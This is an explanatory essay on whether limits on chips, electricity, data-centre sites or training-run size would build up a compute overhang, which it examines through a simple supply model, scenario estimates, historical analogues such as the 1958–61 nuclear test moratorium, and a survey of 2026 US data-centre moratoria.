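# Overhangs from restricting one input to AI training while the others accumulate

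## What is an overhang, and why is it raised against limits on AI?

In debates on AI policy, an overhang is the amount by which AI developers could quickly raise the scale or capability of their systems if a limit ended. The term appears most often in an objection to pauses. If a government restricts one input to AI training, such as electricity, companies can go on acquiring the others. Once the limit ends, they may be able to train far larger models within months, so that a long delay ends in a sudden jump. The strength of this objection depends on how the inputs combine in training.

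### What a training run needs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeated arithmetic on text and other data. A frontier training run produces a model among the most capable of its time. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP, so a run of 1e28 FLOP takes 10^28 operations.

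Compute is the computing work available to train or run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, names data centres and power as the other two ingredients. These are all inputs to training, as are money, data, algorithms and researchers.

Chips, power and sites are complements: each is useful only together with the others, and a chip without electricity computes nothing. One of Nvidia's racks, a cabinet of 72 GPUs, can need up to 142 kilowatts, according to the technical documents that IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cites. A site with 100 megawatts can therefore run about 700 such racks at full draw, leaving aside the power that cooling takes. A company with 1,000 racks there leaves 300 of them dark, and buying another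 thousand changes nothing. In symbols, the number of working racks is

$$R = \min\left(N,\ \frac{P}{p},\ S\right)$$

where N is the number of racks the company owns, P the power it has, p the power one rack draws and S the number of racks its buildings can hold. The largest possible run is R times the speed of a rack times the length of the run. Whichever term is smallest marks the binding input: its shortage sets the size of the largest run, and more of the others would not help.

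Money and algorithms fit the formula less well. Money can buy the other inputs, but only after a lead time, the delay between ordering an input and being able to use it. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute, lets a developer get more out of a given R and can partly make up for a shortage of machines.

### Which input binds in 2026

The input that most constrains AI has changed several times since 2023. Chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, held back production that year, according to CNAS. Power for data centres was the usual constraint through 2024 and 2025, and in early 2026 the constraint shifted to the chips themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". Processors and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data were especially scarce.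 TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. TSMC and the large memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new factory takes two to four years to build, so output in 2026 depended on investment decisions that cautious firms had made well before demand surged.

Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* similarly reported in May that the five biggest cloud companies had tripled their capital spending since 2024, while their hardware suppliers had raised theirs by only half. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said there were too few chips to fill the data centres then under construction.

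By October the worry had reversed. The Week's *Data centers* collected reports of missing gas turbines, grid constraints, labour shortages and local opposition, along with a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may materialise in the near term. It quoted a Bloomberg columnist's warning about companies "with too many chips and not enough operable server farms", and Amazon was reportedly keeping some Nvidia racks in warehouses because it lacked the power to run them. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, put the losses in November's stock-market crash at about $3 trillion and attributed the fall in AI stocks to a recognition that revenue would not match investment. They cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner of $7 trillion in infrastructure spending through 2030 against $3.6 trillion in related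 revenue. At the end of the month Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, wrote that Anthropic was handing back chips, SpaceX was cutting its rental prices and there was talk of a glut.

Yet that same November, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, Altman said that supply still lagged demand for the moment, though he warned chipmakers that several of them might be counting on the same orders. The memory maker Micron had already signed contracts for more than three quarters of its fiscal 2027 deliveries.

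Some of this evidence comes from interested parties. TSMC makes wafers, so its chief executive has an interest in calling them the bottleneck, and CNAS wants tighter export controls, which are easier to argue for when chips are scarce. The later reports are mostly press round-ups, opinion pieces and a newsletter. But some of the disagreement reflects real differences between companies. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025, and a few months later OpenAI executives said that their own constraint had moved from power to chips. Most likely, chips limited most large developers in the first half of 2026, and power, sites and perhaps money limited a growing number by the autumn. Legislators who restrict one input may find that a different input is scarce by the time the rule takes effect.

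### What the word means

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, gives the definition that best suits the policy question. The size of an overhang depends on how far the leading labs could quickly raise the capabilities of their systems, mainly through larger training runs, if they wanted to and were allowed to. He measures it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A lab that trains at 1e26 FLOP under a legal limit, and could start a 1e27 run as soon as the limit was lifted, has a tenfold overhang. The word "quickly" excludes growth that would first require years of construction. The definition describes a potential, so the overhang exists while the limit lasts, even if no lab ever gets to use it.

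Other writers use the word differently. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) uses "hardware overhang" for the improvement in chips that builds up while a pause holds back software. She measures it by how much computation a dollar buys, which need not grow at the same rate as the largest training run. A looser sense covers any stock of cheap hardware that exists before the software that will use it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which spread when homes and offices already had computers, many with modems. A third sense concerns running models after training. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guesses that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 10,000 GPUs to train and about 8 to run, in which case the training GPUs could run more than a thousand copies at once.

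Discussions of a limit on a single input usually concern one of two cases. In the first, a government restricts the production or sale of chips while utilities and builders go on adding power and sites. When the rule ends, data centres with power are ready, and the speed of the jump depends on how fast chips arrive. In the second, a government restricts power or sites while factories keep making chips. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to ban the construction of data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. Under this kind of rule, chips pile up if companies keep buying ones they cannot switch on, and the chips sit idle until they have electricity. Both cases are supply restrictions, which limit how much of an input firms may make, sell, build or connect. A run-size cap instead forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP, without limiting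 the supply of any input.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection took shape in the 2023 debate over an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Belrose made it a main argument against pausing, and Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, listed "compute overhang" among the drawbacks of a short pause. The objection returned in 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, reports that he counted a "minimal compute overhang" among the things going well without a pause.

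Many newer proposals target inputs to AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative form of pacing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move compute from capabilities research to work such as serving customers.

For a limit of this kind to end in a dangerous jump, six things have to hold.

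1. The restricted input was binding. If companies have an input in surplus, a mild limit on it leaves the largest run where it was, and lifting the limit releases nothing. Lifting it also helps only as far as the next shortage. If a rule halves the chips that a company would have bought, but its power would have run out at two thirds of that number anyway, the end of the rule raises its compute by a third and no more. Astral Codex Ten's case against a six-month pause sits awkwardly with this condition. Most people, it reports, expect companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big run, which would make the pause useless; but a pause that delays no run can hardly cause a jump when it ends.

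2. The other inputs keep accumulating. Belrose thinks they would, because GPUs serve gamers, scientists and businesses as well as AI labs, so that governments would find hardware research much harder to stop than software. Astral Codex Ten likewise expects a pause to slow algorithms very slightly and hardware not at all. Against this, AI Impacts points to feedback loops: better models bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, and a pause weakens all three. Companies also look ahead. One that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, as CNAS notes, which in turn gives chipmakers less reason to expand. In that case part of the feared stockpile never comes into being.

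3. The limit ends suddenly. It might expire on a fixed date, or lapse when some condition is met. A court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival's breakthrough. Evasion has the same effect as repeal for whoever manages it. AI Impacts regards a sudden end as plausible but far from inevitable, and adds that under a stable rule that nobody can evade, the overhang does not matter, because nobody can use it. Belrose doubts that politics would ever deliver a carefully staged phase-out.

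4. Developers can restore the restricted input fast. After a run-size cap they have nothing to restore, since the machines are already running. After a supply restriction they face the lead times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a significant upgrade of a chip factory at about two years. Among very large data centres, it allows two years from the start of construction for an expansion in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion site of more than 1.5 gigawatts.

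5. Labs can turn the stock into larger runs at once. This is the dispute between catch-up, in which a lab returns to the level that the old trend would have reached, and merely resuming the old growth rate from the paused level, in which a pause of two years costs two years for good. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in between and does not claim to know where. Its main reason for doubting full catch-up is practice: a 1e28 run would go better for a lab that had done a 1e27 run a year earlier, and some algorithmic improvements appear, or start to pay, only at larger scale.

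6. Fast catch-up is worse than steady growth. Gradual progress, in Astral Codex Ten's account, lets developers find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones. Belrose goes further and attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their makers never intended) to scenarios of sudden growth. The comparison that AI Impacts proposes is between two years of progress spread over two years and two years of standstill followed by the same progress in an instant. A critic of the objection can grant that the second is more abrupt and still prefer it, if people put the standstill to good use.

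Most of these conditions can be partly met, and a limit that partly meets them produces a smaller or slower jump. A cap on the size of training runs comes closest to meeting them all, because chips, power and sites keep accumulating and stay in working order. A developer could reassign them to one large run as soon as the cap ended, slowed mainly by its lack of practice at that scale. Supply restrictions meet fewer of the conditions, since somebody still has to make the chips or connect the power after they end.

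History offers little help in judging how often every step in the chain holds. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* starts from a five-year ban on AI progress while hardware improves, looks for the same pattern in other technologies, and finds no case of it. This is weak evidence against the objection, because few technologies have anything like training compute, a single quantity that developers increase every year and that a government could limit. AI Impacts doubts that a good analogue exists. It still considers the blanket claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong", since some ways of slowing it, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, leave no unused stock to release later.

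## How large could the jump be when a limit ends?

After a two-year cap on the size of training runs, developers could start a run about seven times larger almost at once, if hardware keeps growing at its 2026 rate. After a two-year halt in chip production, their compute would grow by perhaps 1.6 times in the first year, less than in an ordinary year. Both figures come from a simple model of chips and power and depend heavily on its assumptions.

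### A model with two terms

The formula for working racks is easier to apply over several years in units of compute. Let C be the compute that all existing AI chips would supply if every one of them had electricity, P the power that data centres can deliver to them, and E the compute that one unit of power yields. Usable compute is then

$$U = \min(C,\ E \times P)$$

A finished building without a grid connection counts here as missing power, so sites need no term of their own.

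The most recent growth rate for C comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. In November 2026 its *Data Insights* series estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 includes the boom that followed ChatGPT. The capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, though the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. At 2.6 times a year, C would grow 6.8 times in two years, compared with almost 11 times at the older rate.

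Chips also do about 40 percent more work per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If compute grows 2.6 times a year and efficiency 1.4 times, the power the chips need grows about 1.9 times. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3 times a year, while the record for compute doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year. The ratio of compute to power therefore grows about 1.4 times a year at the largest sites too.

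For the level of P, Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their maximum power draw, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling. This is a high estimate of actual use because it assumes that all the chips run at full power at the same time. If the total grows 1.9 times a year, it will be a little over 100 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

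The underlying database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, covers chips that makers have delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were working, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million. So C was already between 1.25 and 1.7 times U with no limit in force, because installation takes time. The cases below leave out this gap and start with chips and power in balance, each at a value of 1.

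### Three limits of two years each

Suppose a government freezes the largest run at its present size but does not restrict the supply of chips and power. After two years both terms have reached 6.8, while the largest run is still 1. Since the machines are already running, a developer can launch a run 6.8 times larger as soon as it has prepared one. The largest run with a public estimate from Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, though developers have disclosed little about newer models. If a cap at that size ended after two years, a developer could launch a run of about 3.4e27 FLOP.

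The world average may understate the jump for the leading AI companies. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to a rise from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If a cap had begun at the end of 2023 and had not slowed that expansion, OpenAI would have had 17 times as much compute two years later. The record for compute at a single site would grow about elevenfold in two years at its recent rate. But a company's compute cannot grow faster than the world's for long. The five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two leaders start with a fifth of it and their share grows by a third each year, they would hold about 80 percent within five years, and after that their compute could grow little faster than chip production.

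This case also assumes that companies keep buying chips while the cap lasts. That seems fair if the cap applies only to frontier runs. More than half of the world's AI compute goes to other uses, such as choosing posts and advertisements on social networks, and the labs need much of theirs to serve paying customers.

Now suppose that the government stops chip production instead, and leaves power and sites alone. C stays at 1. Even if builders and utilities carry on, U stays at 1 too, because the smaller term sets it. When the factories reopen, they still have to make the chips. The stock grew from 0.38 to 1 in the last year before the halt, so the factories added 0.62. If they return to that output, the stock reaches 1.6 after one year and 2.2 after two. An ordinary year would have multiplied it by 2.6.

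That estimate is a little low, because factory output was rising through the last year. At the pace of the final quarter, the factories would add about 0.85 in a year, for a multiple of 1.85. The first year would bring the full 2.6 only if output resumed its old growth on the first day, which would require engineers, suppliers and customers to be ready by then. Even in that case, compute would stay two years behind its old path permanently, so none of these scenarios includes a jump.

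A freeze on power falls between the two. Factories keep making chips, so after two years C is 6.8 while P is still 1. Companies can replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt, which raises E, and therefore U, to about 2.0. Roughly 70 percent of the compute that chipmakers have sold then has no electricity. What happens when the freeze ends depends on what builders did during it.

If they have built data centres and power plants and lack only permission to switch them on, U can rise from 2.0 to 6.8, a factor of 3.4. On the 30-gigawatt estimate, however, no grid could make the necessary connections within months, because they would total more than 70 gigawatts, over twice the peak demand of New York State.

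If the freeze also stopped construction, power afterwards grows at best at its old pace. In the last year before the freeze, power grew by 46% of the level it had reached when the freeze began. Adding that much again, along with another year of better chips, multiplies U by about 2.0 in the first year. Builders who start from empty land may need nearly two years to finish a large site, and until it opens, U gains only the factor of 1.4 from better chips.

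| Two-year limit | Largest possible run when the limit ends (start = 1) | What becomes possible | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on run size | 1 | 6.8 within months | 6.8 |
| Power frozen, sites built but not connected | 2.0 | 6.8 as fast as utilities can connect them | 3.4 |
| Power frozen, no sites built | 2.0 | 4.0 after one year | 2.0 |
| Chip production halted | 1 | 1.6 after one year | 1.6 |
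| *No limit, one ordinary year* | | | *2.6* |

Only the jumps in the top two rows are larger than an ordinary year's growth. Even those jumps just bring training back to the level it would have reached without a limit.

### The further upstream, the smaller the stock

The order of the rows follows from where each limit acts in the supply chain. Toolmakers equip chip factories, the factories make chips, builders put up data centres, utilities connect them, and developers start a training run. A limit stops work at one of these steps, and the products of earlier steps can accumulate. The further upstream the limit acts, the smaller the stock available when it ends. A limit on the training run leaves the chips and connected data centres ready to use. A limit on the factories leaves only orders and perhaps some unused machine tools, and every later step still has to happen.

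Lead times show how much work remains in each case. According to a table by Epoch AI, a company can rent up to about $30 million worth of GPUs with almost no delay, while buying up to a billion dollars' worth takes about half a year. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years. A very large one, or the power plant to supply it, takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. For an upgrade to an existing factory, the equipment alone, mostly from the Dutch firm ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI adds a year of delay for every tenfold increase in compute.

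xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, where about two years would be typical for a project of that scale, and Epoch AI acknowledges that political will and heavy spending could shorten other projects too. A government that lifted a limit because a rival had pulled ahead would presumably provide both. Epoch AI's estimate of the extra delay per tenfold increase could also be several months too high. Errors of this size would bring a recovery forward by some months, but if the limit had closed chip factories, there would still be no stockpile of chips to use.

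A rule's legal wording can mislead about which stage of the supply chain it limits. A ban on selling chips sounds like a limit on production, but if factories keep running and store what they make, finished chips will be available when the ban ends, and the case is more like the power freeze with completed sites. Similarly, if production halts but companies can still buy factory tools, output could return above its old level. A government that imposes upstream limits cannot quickly undo their effects if it changes its mind, because little is ready to use when they end.

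### How much is sevenfold?

A 6.8-fold jump is moderate by the standards of AI's history. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a plausible range of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds. At the fivefold rate, a 6.8-fold jump equals about 14 months of growth, and a 3.4-fold jump about nine months. By common estimates, OpenAI raised the training compute of its main model from about 3e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023. That is roughly a seventyfold increase, equivalent to more than two successive 6.8-fold jumps.

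The overhang grows quickly with the length of the limit because the stock compounds. A one-year cap leaves an overhang of a factor of 2.6, and a four-year cap leaves one of about 46. On this arithmetic, a six-month pause would leave a factor of about 1.6, too small to notice among the ordinary differences between companies' training runs.

Frontier training compute has also grown faster than the machines it runs on. It grew fivefold a year, while the performance of the leading AI supercomputers rose about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs, and a larger share of a developer's machines in each run, presumably made up the difference. Epoch AI expects that labs could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grows more slowly, by moving machines to training from other work.

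By a rough calculation, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 could have delivered about 2.7e27 FLOP in two months, five times the estimate for Grok 4. This calculation takes an H100 to perform about 1e15 operations per second and uses Epoch AI's assumption that a run achieves about 30 percent of that. OpenAI would have had to switch off ChatGPT, stop all other research and train one model across many sites. A less drastic option is to use a single data centre, such as the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. That site has about 700,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's count and could deliver about 1.1e27 FLOP in the same time.

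So developers have an overhang of perhaps two to five times even with no limit in force. Under a cap on run size, they can't use this reserve, so it adds to the hardware that piles up. When chips or power run short instead, the labs' natural response is to move machines from customers and experiments into training. Their runs then keep growing for a while, and they may have used up the reserve by the time the limit ends. This widens the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table, and it means a supply restriction could take a year or more to slow the largest runs at all.

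### Catching up, or starting again from where they stopped

Having the machines for a run seven times larger does not guarantee a model as good as the old trend would have produced. Stein-Perlman's two models for AI Impacts, catch-up and resumption at the old rate, give opposite answers on how much of the lost ground a lab recovers. A single formula covers both and everything between them:

$$J = g^{\lambda T}$$

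Here J is the factor by which the jump multiplies, g is the yearly growth factor, T is the length of the limit in years, and λ is the share of the lost time that a lab recovers. If g is 2.6 and T is 2, then J is 6.8 with full recovery, 2.6 with half recovery, and 1 with no recovery, which means no jump. The value of λ for AI is unknown.

Two thought experiments help to estimate the size of the jump. If someone had done a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018, how much weaker than GPT-4 would the model have been? If a lab did a 1e28 FLOP run now, how much weaker would the model be than one from a run of the same size in a few years? Stein-Perlman applies the same idea to money by describing two extremes. At one, a lab can turn any sum into training compute, and compute alone determines how capable the model is. At the other, spending on a run far larger than any before it buys almost no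 extra capability.

A lab given GPT-4's computing power in 2018 would probably have trained a much weaker model, because so much of the method behind GPT-4 came later. A lab at the end of a two-year cap on the size of training runs would be in a better position. Its researchers would have spent those years improving methods on runs below the limit, and those gains would multiply the hardware gains. If the policy had also stopped research, the lab's position would be closer to that of the 2018 lab.

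The main argument for resumption is that labs gain practice from successive runs. Epoch AI adds a financial reason: investors prefer to expand about tenfold at a time and see what the new product earns before deciding whether to expand again, because a mistake at a thousand times the scale would be ruinous. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

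These reasons matter little after a two-year cap, because the sevenfold jump would be smaller than a tenfold step. Stein-Perlman gives a tenfold step as an example of useful practice, and investors also think in tenfold steps. After a four-year cap, with a 46-fold stock, a careful lab would probably take at least one intermediate step, which would spread the jump over a year or more. For short caps, λ is likely to be close to 1 for the scale of training and somewhat lower for capability.

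How much a lab loses by pausing alone also depends on the model. If labs catch up after a pause, a leader that stops for two years can recover most of its position, but if they merely resume where they stopped, it permanently loses two years of lead. Opponents of pauses often warn of both a lost lead and a sudden jump, but catching up makes the jump larger and the lost lead smaller, while merely resuming does the opposite. If labs partly catch up, both dangers can be real but moderate.

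### Overhangs in other technologies

History might show which model is closer to the truth. Jeffrey Heninger, also writing for AI Impacts, searched for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear case. He looked for pauses with an outside cause in several hundred graphs from two collections: 21 case studies of sudden progress, and a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies over time. He also considered products that governments had banned and later allowed again.

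Heninger's closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when war turned industry to other purposes, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engines kept improving, especially jet engines, which private buyers could hardly get before 1958. Once somebody put a jet engine in a record car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it stalled again before quite reaching the old trend. Heninger notes that few people cared enough about the record to spend much money on it. With more at stake, somebody might have used a jet engine earlier and smoothed out the jump.

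Fibre-optic cables show the expected shape even more clearly: a trend, a pause and a rapid return. But the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work at the same time. Particle accelerators progressed in similar waves as one design after another reached its limits. American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, looked like a promising case because it ended completely and other industries had kept improving in the meantime. Heninger found no usable alcohol prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

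Heninger suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, strict guidelines replaced biologists' 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments. Second, investors and talented people leave a field that a government has stopped, and people return more slowly than money does. Third, if the restricted technology accounts for much of the demand for its own input, progress in the input slows too. For AI, Heninger expects growth to resume at a similar or slower rate, though he still thinks an overhang is plausible and worth worrying about.

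In a reply on the AI Impacts page, a reader objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so no progress accumulates during a pause. AI progress may instead be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not the frontier labs pause. The objection is a good one for a policy that caps run size, since a cap doesn't restrict the supply of compute and affects only part of the demand. It is much weaker for a ban on all AI development, which would remove most of chipmakers' incentive to improve AI chips, and it doesn't apply to a halt in chip production. Heninger's graphs also mostly track cost or performance, and few cover a technology whose users could multiply its scale by spending more, as AI labs can with training compute.

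### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear test moratorium is a case closer to a cap. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They kept designing and producing warheads, so the moratorium blocked only the last step. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later.

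By the usual tallies, the Soviet Union and the United States together conducted about 1.6 times as many nuclear tests in 1962 as in 1958, the last year before their moratorium. Soviet tests went from 34 in 1958 to none in 1959 and 1960, 59 in the last four months of 1961 and 79 in 1962. American tests went from 77 in 1958 to 10 in 1961 and 96 in 1962. The Soviet Union also exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons on 30 October 1961, two months after it resumed testing. That bomb was more than three times as powerful as the largest before it, which the United States tested in 1954.

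The burst of testing did not fully make up for the pause. Tests had roughly doubled every year from 1956 to 1958, and the 1962 total was far below that trend. If both countries had held their 1958 pace, they would have carried out 444 tests from 1959 to 1962, but they carried out 244. The Soviet Union did catch up by this measure, with 138 tests compared with 136 at its 1958 pace. The moratorium probably also inflated the 1958 pace, because both sides hurried through tests that year before it took effect.

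The moratorium is a partial counterexample to Heninger's finding. It had an outside cause and ended suddenly, designs and warheads had built up in the meantime, and a burst of tests followed within weeks. But the number of tests measures activity rather than progress in weapons, and it was also driven up by the Berlin crisis of 1961 and then by the prospect of a treaty, which banned atmospheric tests in August 1963. Heninger dismissed a similar case that readers had raised, the rapid growth of the US Navy after the interwar naval treaties, on the grounds that a navy's size mostly follows the international situation. He had also found the tonnage data too unreliable to use.

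Preparation also affected how soon each country resumed large-scale testing after the moratorium. The Soviet Union chose when to resume and was ready. The United States had let its readiness to test decline, and it did not begin its large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. Similarly, when a cap on training ends, developers that have kept their machines, staff and plans ready for a large run would jump first, and a developer that expected the cap to last would need months to follow.

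## Do chips pile up when power and sites are restricted?

The estimate that a two-year freeze on power would leave about 70 percent of the world's AI compute unpowered assumes that companies keep buying chips at the old rate. Even without a freeze, companies took delivery of chips in 2025 and 2026 that they could not yet switch on. But companies that expected no power for two years, rather than a delay, would probably store far fewer chips than the factories could make.

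### Racks in warehouses

The best evidence comes from Amazon. In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal emails from August in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks that month and another $3 billion worth every month for the foreseeable future. Under a process called Early Rack Receipt, AWS took ownership of the racks before their destinations were ready. According to the summary in Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but no electricity for them, and at least one team saw no clear way to move incoming racks into data centres.

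The server hardware website ServeTheHome estimates that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation costs roughly $3.7 million, and expects the newer GB300 racks, which Amazon was buying, to cost more. At $4 million each, $3 billion buys 750 racks, which together draw a little over 100 megawatts at full load. A year of monthly deliveries that size would need about 1.3 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

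The press accounts do not give figures for how many of these racks sat in warehouses, or for how long. An Amazon spokesperson defended keeping finished hardware near where the company will install it, and IBTimes UK cautions that the emails do not prove that all the incoming racks were idle. In August, AWS and Nvidia announced that they would install two million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028. That is about 1,150 racks of 72 GPUs a month, so AWS could use everything that arrives early if its sites open on time.

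A year earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company had too little electricity to run all its GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *If Microsoft can't source enough electricity to power all the AI GPUs*. Fortune (2025) reported that data centres in Santa Clara, California, were also standing empty, waiting for power.

The only industry-wide figure is a guess by Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, who estimated in September 2026 that chips worth $200 billion to $300 billion were in storage or without power. At $4 million a rack, that is 50,000 to 75,000 racks, which would draw 7 to 11 gigawatts at full power. Ordinary delays between sale and installation could account for much of this. On Epoch AI's figures, the chips sold by the end of 2025 but still awaiting installation would alone have needed about 6 to 12 gigawatts.

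These shortages came from slow builders and utilities, not from a pause. Infobae reports that Amazon found so few plumbers and electricians in west Texas that it expected to build housing for construction workers, who would have to stay for the two or three years that a project takes. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data-centre developers will fall 32 gigawatts short of what they need through 2028, a gap of 34 percent. The Amazon case shows how a chip overhang can form, because the company bought chips before it had the power to run them. It is weak evidence of how large the overhang would be under a freeze, because Amazon was buying for sites that it expected to open.

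### The restrictions in force

In 2026, American states and towns began to limit power and sites by law. The table lists the main rules as of the end of November.

| Place | What the rule stops | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | State environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more | About a year from 14 July 2026, with no fixed deadline | Expected to end around July 2027 |
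| Texas, grid | Approval of new connections for data centres | From 3 August 2026, during a state audit | Audit report due 10 December |
| Texas, permits | Air and other environmental permits | From 21 September 2026 | Ended 16 November |
| Towns and counties | Mostly new applications, often above 25 MW | Typically six to 12 months | Nearly 500 communities in October |
| Maine | Permits for data centres of 20 MW or more | Until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |

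New York has the country's first statewide moratorium on permits for large data centres, but it has many gaps. Governor Kathy Hochul's order lasts until a state agency finishes an environmental study, which she expects to take about a year (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, developers whose applications were complete before July can proceed, local authorities can still issue their own permits, and data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or research are exempt.

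Texas imposed two pauses on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott first stopped approvals of grid connections while the grid operator, ERCOT, audited every data centre that wanted one. In September he told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits as well (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that regulators let ERCOT go on processing projects during the audit. The permit pause ended weeks before the audit did. The permit pause may return, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott on 3 November, has promised a moratorium until legislators pass new rules. She takes office on 19 January (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026).

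Local pauses on data centers multiplied during the year. Deseret News (2026) cited a tracker that counted 69 in April, most lasting six to 12 months. By October, nearly 500 communities had a moratorium or ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Trackers differ widely in what they count, and the Bipartisan Policy Center found only 54 local moratoria in late July, according to S&P Global. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, found that 46 of the 47 votes favoured limits. Four more votes were due in December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota. In Maine, where the statewide bill failed, at least 21 municipalities have their own limits, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

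The stated length of a local pause is a poor guide to its real length. In Indiana, where 32 counties have moratoria, Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026) describes how DeKalb County's six-month pause expired in October, Marion County's runs to the end of 2027, and Starke County adopted an outright ban. Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to 30 June 2027. A company facing a six-month pause therefore has to guess whether power will return in six months, in several years or never.

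So far the rules have delayed little capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared each active restriction with the records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts of the roughly 21 planned in the affected areas, are likely to be late. New York's order accounts for 0.8 gigawatts of the delayed capacity. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2027, and buildings for 22 of those are already under construction.

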